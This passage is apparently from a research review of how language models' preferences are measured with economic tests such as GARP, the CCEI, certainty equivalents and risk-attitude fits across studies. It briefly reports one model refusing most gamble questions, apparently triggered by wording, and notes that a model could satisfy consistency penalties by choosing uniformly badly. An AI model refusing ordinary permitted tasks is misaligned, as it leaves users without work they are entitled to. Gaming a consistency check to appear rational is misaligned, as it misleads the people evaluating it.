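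### Whether stated values agree with each other

A model can rank items transitively and still give inconsistent numerical values for them. Some shopping and planning tools ask a language model how much a user would pay for various items, fit a utility function to the answers and choose on the user's behalf. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether one utility function could reproduce such answers.

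One study gave six models a short description of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. It then asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $420 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $450 for a flight that costs $350. The flights are then worth $120 and $100 more to the person than they cost, so the second would need a $20 discount to be as good as the first. If the model's direct answer is that the second could cost $15 more and still be as good as the first, its answers differ by $35 and favor different flights.

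Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, in nine groups. The test allowed each item any dollar value and assumed only that an offer is worth its item's value minus its price, which rules out effects of wealth or a tight budget. All six models failed the overall test. Five were inconsistent in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B was inconsistent in four. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel test used only three kinds of room, in different combinations with prices, so the difference may come from the test's design.

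Answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13%, they clearly favored opposite offers. Two tools that each used a different kind of question would therefore sometimes buy different items. Qwen had the fewest significant differences but the largest error for hotels, so its low count may reflect noisier answers rather than better consistency.

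The direct price comparisons didn't always agree with each other either. If B is worth $30 more than A, and C is worth $20 more than B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. Ford and colleagues compared such sums with direct answers and found significant differences in 6% to 69% of cases, though reversals were rare. In a small additional test, they split four single-feature changes into smaller steps. For every model, the average error was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. Small, consistent errors could cause this, since an error of $2 per step adds up to $32 over 16 steps.

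People's stated values also depend on how someone asks the question. Ford and colleagues didn't test people on the same items, so their results don't show whether models are less consistent than the users they stand in for, or which kind of question better captures what those users want.

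## Budget and portfolio experiments from economics

Researchers can also learn what a system values by giving it a budget, varying the prices and recording what it buys, instead of asking it to name prices or compare pairs of options. With each purchase, the system turns down everything else the budget would have covered, so a few dozen purchases can reveal many contradictions among its choices. Economists designed these experiments for people and have run them on language models since 2023.

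### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars to spend on apples and pears each day. On Monday apples cost 1 dollar and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys 5 pears. On Tuesday apples cost 2 dollars and pears cost 1, and the shopper buys 5 apples.

| | Cost of 5 pears | Cost of 5 apples |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | $10 (bought) | $5 |
| Tuesday | $5 | $10 (bought) |

On Monday the shopper could have bought 5 apples and had 5 dollars left for more fruit. If more fruit is always better, Monday's purchase shows a preference for 5 pears over 5 apples. Tuesday's purchase shows the opposite, so no single utility function can account for both.

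The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those across longer chains of purchases. Bundle A is revealed preferred to bundle B if the chooser bought A when B was affordable, or if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. Choices satisfy GARP if the chooser never buys B when A is revealed preferred to B and would have cost less.

Afriat's theorem of 1967 states that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best one within its budget. To check this, give each purchase t a utility u_t and a positive number λ_t, which acts as the value of an extra dollar. The purchases fit a utility function exactly when some set of these numbers satisfies, for every pair of purchases s and t,

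u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of bundle s at prices t − amount spent on t)

For the shopper, this requires u(apples) − u(pears) ≤ −5λ₁ and u(pears) − u(apples) ≤ −5λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

The theorem assumes that the chooser would always like more of something. Without that assumption, any purchases would pass the test, because a shopper who was indifferent between all bundles could buy anything. We would then learn as little from the test as from fitting a utility function to whatever the parking robot did.

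### The critical cost efficiency index

A single mistake is enough to violate GARP, so economists usually report how large the violations are. To compute the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), they count a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the chooser spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the choices don't contradict each other. The shopper's rejected bundles each cost half the budget, so the choices contradict each other for every e above 0.5, and the CCEI is 0.5. Choices that satisfy GARP have a CCEI of 1.

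Many papers interpret a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the chooser wastes 20% of its income. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste assumes a level of welfare the chooser could have reached with less money, but no utility function fits these choices. He also shows that choosers with the same score can differ greatly in consistency. In his example, two shoppers each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Over ten purchases, one shopper departs from their usual tastes only once, while the other alternates between the two sets. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst contradiction and not on how many there are. A score close to 1 is therefore easy to interpret, because it means every contradiction is small, but lower scores are hard to compare.

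### How often random choices pass

A high score means little if a chooser without preferences would also get one. A chooser that picks a random point on each of the shopper's two budget lines violates GARP only if it buys fewer than 3⅓ apples on Monday and fewer than 3⅓ pears on Tuesday. Each has a probability of one third, so both happen one time in nine, and the random chooser passes the other eight times.

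More budgets make the test harder to pass by chance, but more goods can make it easier. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of purchases, the chance that random choices pass approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. When someone spreads a budget randomly over hundreds of goods, the randomness largely averages out, and the purchases resemble those of a shopper who spends the same amount on every good. Such a shopper maximizes a utility function. A language model that fills a large shopping basket could therefore pass GARP without having meaningful preferences.

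### GPT-3.5 and later models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first of these experiments on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. In each run, the model made 25 decisions about how to divide 100 points between two goods, whose prices changed from one decision to the next. The researchers did 100 runs for each of four pairs of goods: payments from two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. They also gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample. The test had high power to detect random choice, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

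Between 81 and 95 of every 100 GPT-3.5 runs had no violations. The table gives average CCEI scores, including scores for two variations of the task. In one, the prompt gave the price as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left the budgets unchanged. In the other, the model picked from 11 points on the budget line instead of naming its own split.

| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | Prices reworded | Eleven options |
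|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The same changes lowered people's scores for risk and time, but by less. The sampling temperature and the demographic details in the prompt made no difference.

The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to these choices raise doubts about what the high scores measure. GPT-3.5 gave the two goods almost equal weight in all four domains, with almost the same curvature in each. Its choices come close to maximizing √A + √B, whether A and B are amounts of meat and tomatoes or payments to itself and a stranger. It gave its own payment a weight of 0.512 out of 1, compared with 0.735 for people.

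Dividing the points in proportion to the exchange rates would produce the same choices. If a point buys two units of A or one of B, this rule puts two thirds of the points into A. A model that applied the rule to the numbers in the prompt would satisfy GARP perfectly without having any attitude to risk, delay or strangers. It would also probably make mistakes when the prompt gave the prices in another form. Chen and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that GPT-3.5 falls back on splits common in text, such as 50–50, when the wording is unfamiliar.

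Large newer models were less sensitive to changes in format. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which scored between 0.994 and 1.000 however the questions were arranged. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored between 0.953 and 0.994 when they made one decision at a time. When all 25 decisions came in one prompt, Qwen's score for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739, and Llama's score for social choices fell from 0.968 to 0.756. Multiple-choice answers also lowered both models' scores.

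Wang and colleagues also told the models to act as people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities, education levels and occupations. These personas never changed the CCEI significantly, but they significantly changed about 36% of the results when the same models played economic games, such as dividing money with another player. A persona can apparently change a model's preferences without making it less consistent. This may not hold for every persona, since a 2025 study by Wen found that roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

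Models did much worse on moral questions. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) compared the consistency of 39 models with that of random choices from the same options. Only seven models beat 95% of the random choosers, and about two would do so by luck. More advanced models may also not be more consistent in every kind of preference task. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases, and found that larger and more advanced models answered preference questions more like people. Consistency within one procedure doesn't guarantee consistency between procedures, either. In *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, often chose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other.

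### GARP does not test expected utility

Choices with a CCEI of 1 fit some utility function over bundles, but they may still violate expected utility theory. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two accounts pays out, and a chooser puts all 100 of its points into account A in every round. Its CCEI is 1 because its choices maximize the money in A. But in a round where each point buys 1 dollar in A or 2 dollars in B, it chooses an even chance of 100 dollars over an even chance of 200. No expected utility maximizer whose utility increases with money would choose this.

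*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes extended versions of the CCEI that catch such cases by measuring how far the budgets must shrink before the choices also fit expected utility. Chen and colleagues didn't use these scores, but their estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 was closer to expected utility than people were. With even odds, expected utility requires a weight of 0.5 on the better outcome, and the estimate was 0.508 for GPT-3.5 and 0.618 for people. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that nobody appears to have tested a language model for subjective expected utility, a stronger property in which one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain all its budget choices.

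### Reading preferences from logits

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Each prompt described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), asked which the model preferred, and ended with "I choose Option". For the seven models with public weights, they recorded the logits for "A" and "B" and treated the gap between them as a difference in utility. For the five private models, they mostly estimated the same quantity from repeated answers.

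They tested six properties, scoring each from 0 to 1:

| Property | What the test requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability goes to the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 |
| Continuity | On a path from a worse portfolio to a better one, preference over a fixed portfolio switches | 1.000 |
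| Transitivity | Choosing A over B and B over C predicts A over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The completeness test is weaker than the completeness axiom because it checks only that the model gives a valid answer. The monotonicity, continuity and transitivity scores are better evidence of real preferences because those tests corrected for position bias and depended on the returns and risks in the prompt.

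Independence of irrelevant alternatives matters for prediction because the standard logit model assumes it: the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the model's scores for A and B. If D is the change in the log-odds of A over B when the prompt adds a third portfolio, the independence score is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)). Llama 3.1 8B's independence score of 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.17, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15.

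### Stable order, unstable strength

The odds of choosing one option over another can shift without changing which one is preferred. Suppose a third portfolio lowers the log-odds of A over B by 2.7, about as much as Gemma 4's score implies. If the log-odds start at 6, the probability of choosing A over B falls from 99.8% to 96%, so A is still clearly preferred. If they start at 1, the probability falls from 73% to 15%, and the preference reverses.

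The position of the options had the same kind of effect. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven models with public weights picked the same position after the two portfolios had swapped places:

| Type of pair | Average gap in log-odds | Position decided the choice |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better in both respects | 6.1 | 0% |
| More return for more risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Near tie | 1.8 | 42% |

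Buchanan and Foster point out that the effect of position is harmless when the portfolios are identical. However, the portfolios in the middle row differ. A utility function fitted to these models could rank such portfolios correctly and still mispredict how often a model picks the one it prefers.

In Buchanan and Foster's table, the correlation between reflexivity and independence scores across the twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemma 2, for example, scored 0.797 for reflexivity but 0.327 for independence, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 and 0.802. The table therefore doesn't support Buchanan and Foster's account, in which the two are strongly related and the low scores for both come from the same sensitivity to position.

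The size of a model's logits seems to matter more. Tripling all of a model's logits triples every shift in log-odds, which lowers the independence score. Among the seven models with public weights, those whose logits responded more strongly to expected return nearly always had lower scores. A model may therefore score low because its logits are large, rather than because its choices often change.

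### How stable are the measured attitudes to risk?

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a larger β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Differences of this size affect choices. Offered a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, or a 7% return with a standard deviation of 20%, GPT-4o (β = 0.007) should take the safer portfolio and GPT-4o mini (β = 0.004) the riskier one.

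For some models, however, these numbers depend heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt listed the same figures in a compact format, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across all three wordings tested. So a single prompt can't establish that a model has a default attitude to risk, though some models do appear to have one.

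The fit also depends on which portfolios the researchers compare. The utility function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps on pairs they had selected to make β easy to estimate, but 48% to 71% on randomly drawn pairs. The estimates of β were similar for both sets of pairs.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to reason before answering, the position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. Reasoning also lowered β in two of the models and raised it in the other two.

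### Training a model to be consistent

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a risk attitude they had chosen. For each training pair, they calculated the log-odds gap that the target utility function implied and adjusted the network to reproduce it. One version had a target β of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and the other had a target of 0.0045. On new pairs, the estimated values of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456.

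Installing the preference did not by itself make the model consistent. An earlier version of the training reached the same targets but scored only 0.355 and 0.587 for independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for favoring a label, changing the odds when a worse option appeared, and several other inconsistencies. The scores rose to 0.948 and 0.800, though the second is below the untrained model's 0.920. They tested the trained models only on portfolios, so the results don't show whether the new attitude to risk would affect, say, medical or legal advice.

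Andrews proposes a more general way to train models for consistency without choosing a utility function. A program would generate budget problems, collect the model's choices and use 1 − CCEI as the training penalty. This method needs no human ratings or correct answers. GARP is necessary and sufficient for choices to be consistent with maximizing a utility function, so a model that satisfies it can't fail any other test of utility maximization on the same choices. Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways, so that training also penalizes the model for changing its choice when only the wording changes.

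Andrews describes a similar penalty for beliefs, equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance, a bettor can take the other side of both and make 10 cents per dollar staked, whatever the weather. Andrews doesn't report training a model with either penalty.

In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) argue that such penalties could disrupt training in unexpected ways, and that the CCEI is too sensitive to the design of the test to be a good target. They put the consistency into the training data instead. They trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts sequences of numbers, on data from 50,000 simulated shoppers. Each shopper made 50 purchases from random budgets, and the simulation accepted a purchase only if it didn't violate GARP.

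The trained model then used the first 35 decisions of each of 154 real people in an investment experiment to predict their next 15. Its error was 31% lower than the original model's on the first predicted decision and 17% to 18% lower over longer stretches. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so the training helped to predict people whose choices were not perfectly consistent. But Aguiar and Kashaev didn't train a comparison model on simulated shoppers who kept to their budgets and violated GARP, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how prices and budgets limit purchases, and not from learning consistency.

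The experiment is also one of the few direct tests of whether the CCEI indicates how predictable someone is. The correlation between a person's CCEI and the accuracy of the forecasts was 0.456, so the index accounted for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. It is unknown whether the relationship is similar for language models.

### Consistent choices can be bad ones

A model can learn to pass these tests without learning to choose well. It could eliminate the CCEI penalty by always spending half its budget on each of two goods, even if the user needed only one of them. Andrews notes of his own proposal that a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

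The nearly risk-neutral version of Llama, for example, had perfect scores for monotonicity and transitivity and the highest score for independence of any model in the study. But its fitted utility function predicts that it would choose an 18% return with a standard deviation of 55% over a 17% return with a standard deviation of 10% about two-thirds of the time.

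## Gambles, attitudes to risk and the size of the stakes

Simple gambles specify each possible outcome and its probability, so a utility function makes an exact prediction about each gamble. A portfolio's average return and standard deviation don't provide this information. Researchers can also change a single feature of a gamble, such as the size of the prize or who receives it, and see whether the same function still predicts the choice.

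### Certainty equivalents

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the gamble. A coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing has an expected value of 10 tokens. If utility is proportional to tokens, the certainty equivalent is also 10, and the chooser is risk-neutral. If utility is the square root of tokens, the flip has an expected utility of ½ × √20 ≈ 2.24, which equals the utility of 5 tokens, so the certainty equivalent is 5. This chooser is risk-averse and would give up as much as 5 tokens of expected value, called the risk premium, to avoid the gamble. A chooser with a certainty equivalent above 10 would be risk-seeking.

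To estimate a gamble's certainty equivalent, researchers offer the system a choice between the gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. They fit a logistic curve to how often the system chooses each sure amount over the gamble, and find the amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

A single certainty equivalent can't contradict expected utility theory, because any value between 0 and 20 fits some utility function. A certainty equivalent of 7.57, for example, fits a utility of tokens^0.71. Testing the theory requires checking whether that function also predicts choices about other gambles. We also can't tell from this number whether the chooser dislikes uncertainty or just has little use for more tokens, since expected utility theory represents both by the same curve.

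### Twenty tokens or nothing

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered language models this coin flip against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, and asked each question 50 times. A model that maximizes expected value, and takes the sure option when the two are equal, chooses the gamble at 9 tokens and the sure amount at 10, so a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral here.

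The first tests covered fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49. Smaller models changed less smoothly. One "mini" version reached 10.02, and later ones had lower values. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality. Answers became steadier over the generations, and larger models gave steadier answers than smaller ones.

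Four recent models then received 37 rewordings of the prompt and 31 versions with an extra sentence, such as a remark that a financial advisor would review the answer. The table shows how many tokens the certainty equivalent moved by, so higher numbers mean less stability.

| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
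| Wording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

The first row is a standard deviation. The others give the largest difference between versions, with the most extreme fifth left out in the rows for wording and added sentences. By these figures, Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models, although one passage in the paper calls it much more stable than the other three.

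### Expected value as a learned procedure

Mikaelson and colleagues argue that newer models are mostly steadier because they calculate the expected value of each option and pick the higher one, which gives the same answer whatever the wording of the question. In support, they found that older GPT models were closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering or when they saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

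The models' written explanations suggest that learning to calculate was only part of the change. Two other language models classified 13,538 replies in which a model did not choose the option with the higher expected value. In these replies, most of the older models had usually calculated the expected values correctly but then let details of the scenario override them. Newer models paid less attention to those details. When models chose the higher expected value, the share of replies that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its choice.

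A model's choices can also be consistent without maximizing expected value. In some scenarios, the worse outcome had a drastic consequence, such as closing a bridge or seizing a bank. Some models avoided that outcome even when that meant a lower expected value, and rewording the prompt moved their certainty equivalents by only 1% to 6% of the range between the two outcomes. When the worse outcome was a smaller number with no stated consequence, the shift was 15% to 24%. Models seem to choose consistently when the scenario makes one rule obvious, whether to maximize expected value or to avoid disaster.

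*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found the same procedure in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, when it reasoned before answering. Although the prompt gave it no goal, the model switched sharply from the sure option to the gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher. Its fitted utility was almost proportional to money, and it used the stated probabilities with little distortion. However, it almost never gambled when prompted to act afraid, and it gambled even at unfavorable odds when prompted to act angry.

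A linear utility function describes many recent models' choices between simple gambles well. This may be because the models apply a particular method to a familiar kind of problem, rather than because of how much they value money. If so, the function is useful for predicting their choices only where they apply that method.

### Who receives the tokens, and what the tokens buy

Mikaelson and colleagues next told nine models that they were choosing for themselves, for a person or for another AI system. Five models distinguished between recipients:

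| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing for a person. The four models other than Kimi (GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B) stayed between 9.46 and 9.64 for every recipient. The prompt asked the models to estimate what the recipient would prefer, and people are usually risk-averse, so the caution may reflect an estimate of people's preferences. Whatever the reason, a utility function fitted to Kimi's choices for itself would mispredict its choices for a user.

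The researchers then told the models that more tokens would give an AI recipient more computing hardware, or steer it more strongly toward helpful behavior. If the recipient was a person, each token would be worth $10. Of 42 comparisons that passed quality checks, 20 showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious. Gemini responded only to money for a person, which lowered its certainty equivalent by 0.67 tokens. GPT-5.6 did not respond to any of the consequences.

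The effects of the recipient and the consequence were roughly additive. For Gemini, choosing for a person lowered the certainty equivalent by 0.39 and attaching money lowered it by another 0.67, which matches the total change of 1.06. This suggests that researchers may be able to predict behavior without testing every combination of recipient and consequence.

### Pensions, autonomy and refusals

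Thirteen more detailed scenarios covered subjects such as medicine, farming, public transit and an AI system's access to tools. Most models were close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six, while GPT-5.6 and Gemini were strongly risk-averse in only one, about a teachers' pension fund.

In the pension scenario, one fund had a guaranteed annual return over ten years, and the other had an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5 declined the gamble even when the guaranteed return was only 6%. It explained that the fund owed fixed payments to retirees, so a shortfall would do more harm than a surplus would do good. An expected utility model can represent this choice if utility is −1 divided by the fund's final value, but not if utility is the logarithm of that value, which would still favor the gamble.

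Another scenario let an AI system choose between making a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review and taking a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 and Gemini calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and chose it over a sure 34. Opus 5 chose even a sure 14 over the gamble. It explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that human oversight could catch its errors. Calling this risk aversion would be misleading, since Opus 5 rejected the assumption that more autonomy was better. A researcher who assumes the wrong utility scale can mistake a difference in goals for a difference in risk attitude.

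To see how much the scenarios mattered, Mikaelson and colleagues compared each model's choices in them with its choices between bare numbers. Across 21 conditions, context shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13, but it shifted those of their newest successors in only one, the pension fund. The trend is not universal, as GLM-5.2 was more cautious and more responsive to the numbers than GLM-4.6, and Llama 4 was more cautious than Llama 3.3.

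The paper excludes Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because the model refused so often. It refused every time the choice concerned its own tokens and 69% of the time when choosing for a person. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. The paper describes Opus 5.5 as extremely risk-averse, but a refusal is not a choice of the sure amount, and the strong effect of order suggests that the wording triggered many of the refusals. A utility function fitted to its remaining answers would not describe its refusals, which were its most common response to some of these questions.

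### From ten dollars to ten million

In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues scaled up one gamble from an expected value of $10 to $10 million. Each version had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, so the largest paid $5 million or $15 million. The table gives the risk premium as a share of expected value.

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
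| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so miscalculation probably does not explain the added caution. GPT-5.6 was almost perfectly risk-neutral and stable in the token experiment, but that result did not predict its choices about millions of dollars.

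The utility function x^0.25 matches Sonnet 5's 10% premium at $10, but it implies the same percentage premium at every scale. It therefore predicts that Sonnet 5 will value the largest gamble at about $9.0 million, when the actual figure was about $7.6 million. This shows that a function fitted to small stakes can fail at large ones, but it doesn't refute expected utility theory, because a more flexible function with stronger risk aversion at larger amounts could fit both results.

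The softmax model holds the utility function fixed and predicts fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, but in this experiment the switching point moved.

How the models respond to larger stakes also seems to depend on the setup. In a separate set of numeric gambles worth 4 to 200 on average, Llama 4 became more cautious as the stakes rose, while GPT-5.6 and Gemini barely changed. This is almost the opposite of the pattern in the table, though the two sets cover different amounts.

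*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff in a game by the same factor changed how often models cooperated by up to 63.6 percentage points. The scaling only changed the units and had no consequence for anyone. The five models often moved in opposite directions, and much of the change came at payoffs no larger than the original ones. People's responses to real stakes are usually modest and more consistent in direction. The models are therefore unlikely to be copying the human response to high stakes, though they could be copying a distorted version of it.

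In all these experiments, "high stakes" meant large numbers in a prompt. Nobody paid the models or carried out their investments, and Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether the models treated any choice as real. Whether the stakes are real may matter less when a model gives advice, because a user who asks what to do with $10 million also describes the situation in words. The results are weaker evidence of how an agent with access to the money would behave. People tend to become more risk-averse when the money is real, but we don't know whether models do the same.

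### Tiny probabilities and the St. Petersburg game

The most serious risks often combine high stakes with low probabilities, but most gamble experiments don't test low probabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and the main gambles in *Sparks of Rationality* had probabilities from 30% to 70%. Those results can't distinguish a model that maximizes expected value from one that does the same but treats any chance below 1 in 1,000 as zero. Suppose an action earns $10 but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $1 million. The first model would decline because the expected loss is $490, while the second would accept because it treats the $10 gain as certain.

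The St. Petersburg game offers some evidence about small chances. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible flip adds $1 to the expected value:

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum has no limit, yet people will usually pay only a small amount to play. A player whose utility is the logarithm of the winnings would value the game at $4.

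Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the game. Nearly all gave a finite amount, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on the sampling temperature. The researchers then limited the game to 20 flips, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars (about $1 million) if none landed heads, which gives it an expected value of $21. At the higher temperature, they classified 26 of the 28 models as bidding either exactly $21 or an infinite amount.

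The limited game is never better than the original and is sometimes worse, because a player who gets 20 tails in a row could have won more by continuing. But the figures imply that at least eleven models offered more for the limited game than for the original. No utility function that increases with money can explain this, whatever attitude to risk it represents. Plausibly, the models based their bids on expected value when it was a usable number and chose a reasonable-sounding bid when it was infinite. Even when prompted to calculate the expected value first, 23 of the 28 models gave a finite bid for the original game.

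A bid of $21 gives full weight to small chances, since $11 of it comes from prizes won only after ten tails in a row, which happens once in 1,024 games. With no limit on the flips, the same models acted as if such chances mattered much less. The original bids look cautious, but they don't show how a model would weigh a rare disaster described with exact numbers.

Huang and colleagues also changed how much money the player had. With $10,000 and 100 chances to play, 13 to 15 of the models bid $100 per game, the most they could afford. The models mostly answered without extended reasoning, so the results may differ for models that reason at length before answering.

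### Testing the independence axiom

The independence axiom requires a preference between two options to stay the same when the same chance of a common outcome is mixed into both. Certainty equivalents for coin flips can't test this, so a standard test uses two pairs of gambles. The first pair is $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. The second pair divides both chances of winning by four, giving a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility theory requires the same preference in both pairs, but many people choose the sure $3,000 in the first and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. This version of the Allais paradox is called the common ratio effect.

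*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) warns that the usual test is biased against expected utility when choices are noisy. The second pair of gambles divides the chances of winning by four, which also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Suppose a softmax chooser picks the sure $3,000 in the first pair 88% of the time. It will then pick the 25% chance of $3,000 in the second pair only 62% of the time. It will show the common ratio pattern in 33% of trials and the opposite pattern in 7%, although its utilities satisfy independence exactly. Many experiments on people have found the effect, but one set that asked people to value each gamble, instead of choosing between two, found little sign of it overall.

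Even a real violation of expected utility theory can be small. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that, for one set of choices that violate the independence axiom, changing the probabilities by 0.02 is enough to reconcile them with an approximate version of the axiom. This result applies only to the gambles in that example, but it gives one exact meaning to "approximately" satisfying the theory.

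Tak and colleagues tested language models on all four axioms:

- For completeness, a model had to make the same choice when the options swapped places.
- For transitivity, its choices among three options could not form a cycle.
- For continuity, it chose between $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. Its preference had to switch only once.
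- For independence, its preference between two gambles had to stay the same after the researchers mixed a third gamble into both.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, but the results are weaker evidence about preferences than one would expect from the tests' names. The continuity and independence prompts told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so they tested whether it could follow that instruction and do the arithmetic. In the paper's example of an independence question, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who wants more money would prefer the first option, including someone with Allais preferences.

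A stronger test would leave out the instruction to maximize money and use gambles like those in the common ratio example. Buchanan and Foster tested a different property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The lottery tests in *Utility Engineering* did not include that instruction, but they measured average error and did not check for the common ratio pattern.

### Prospect theory as a rival predictor

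Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe choices that expected utility theory gets wrong. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, often the status quo. A common version values a gamble as

V = Σ w(p) · v(x), where v(x) = x^α for gains and v(x) = −λ · |x|^α for losses

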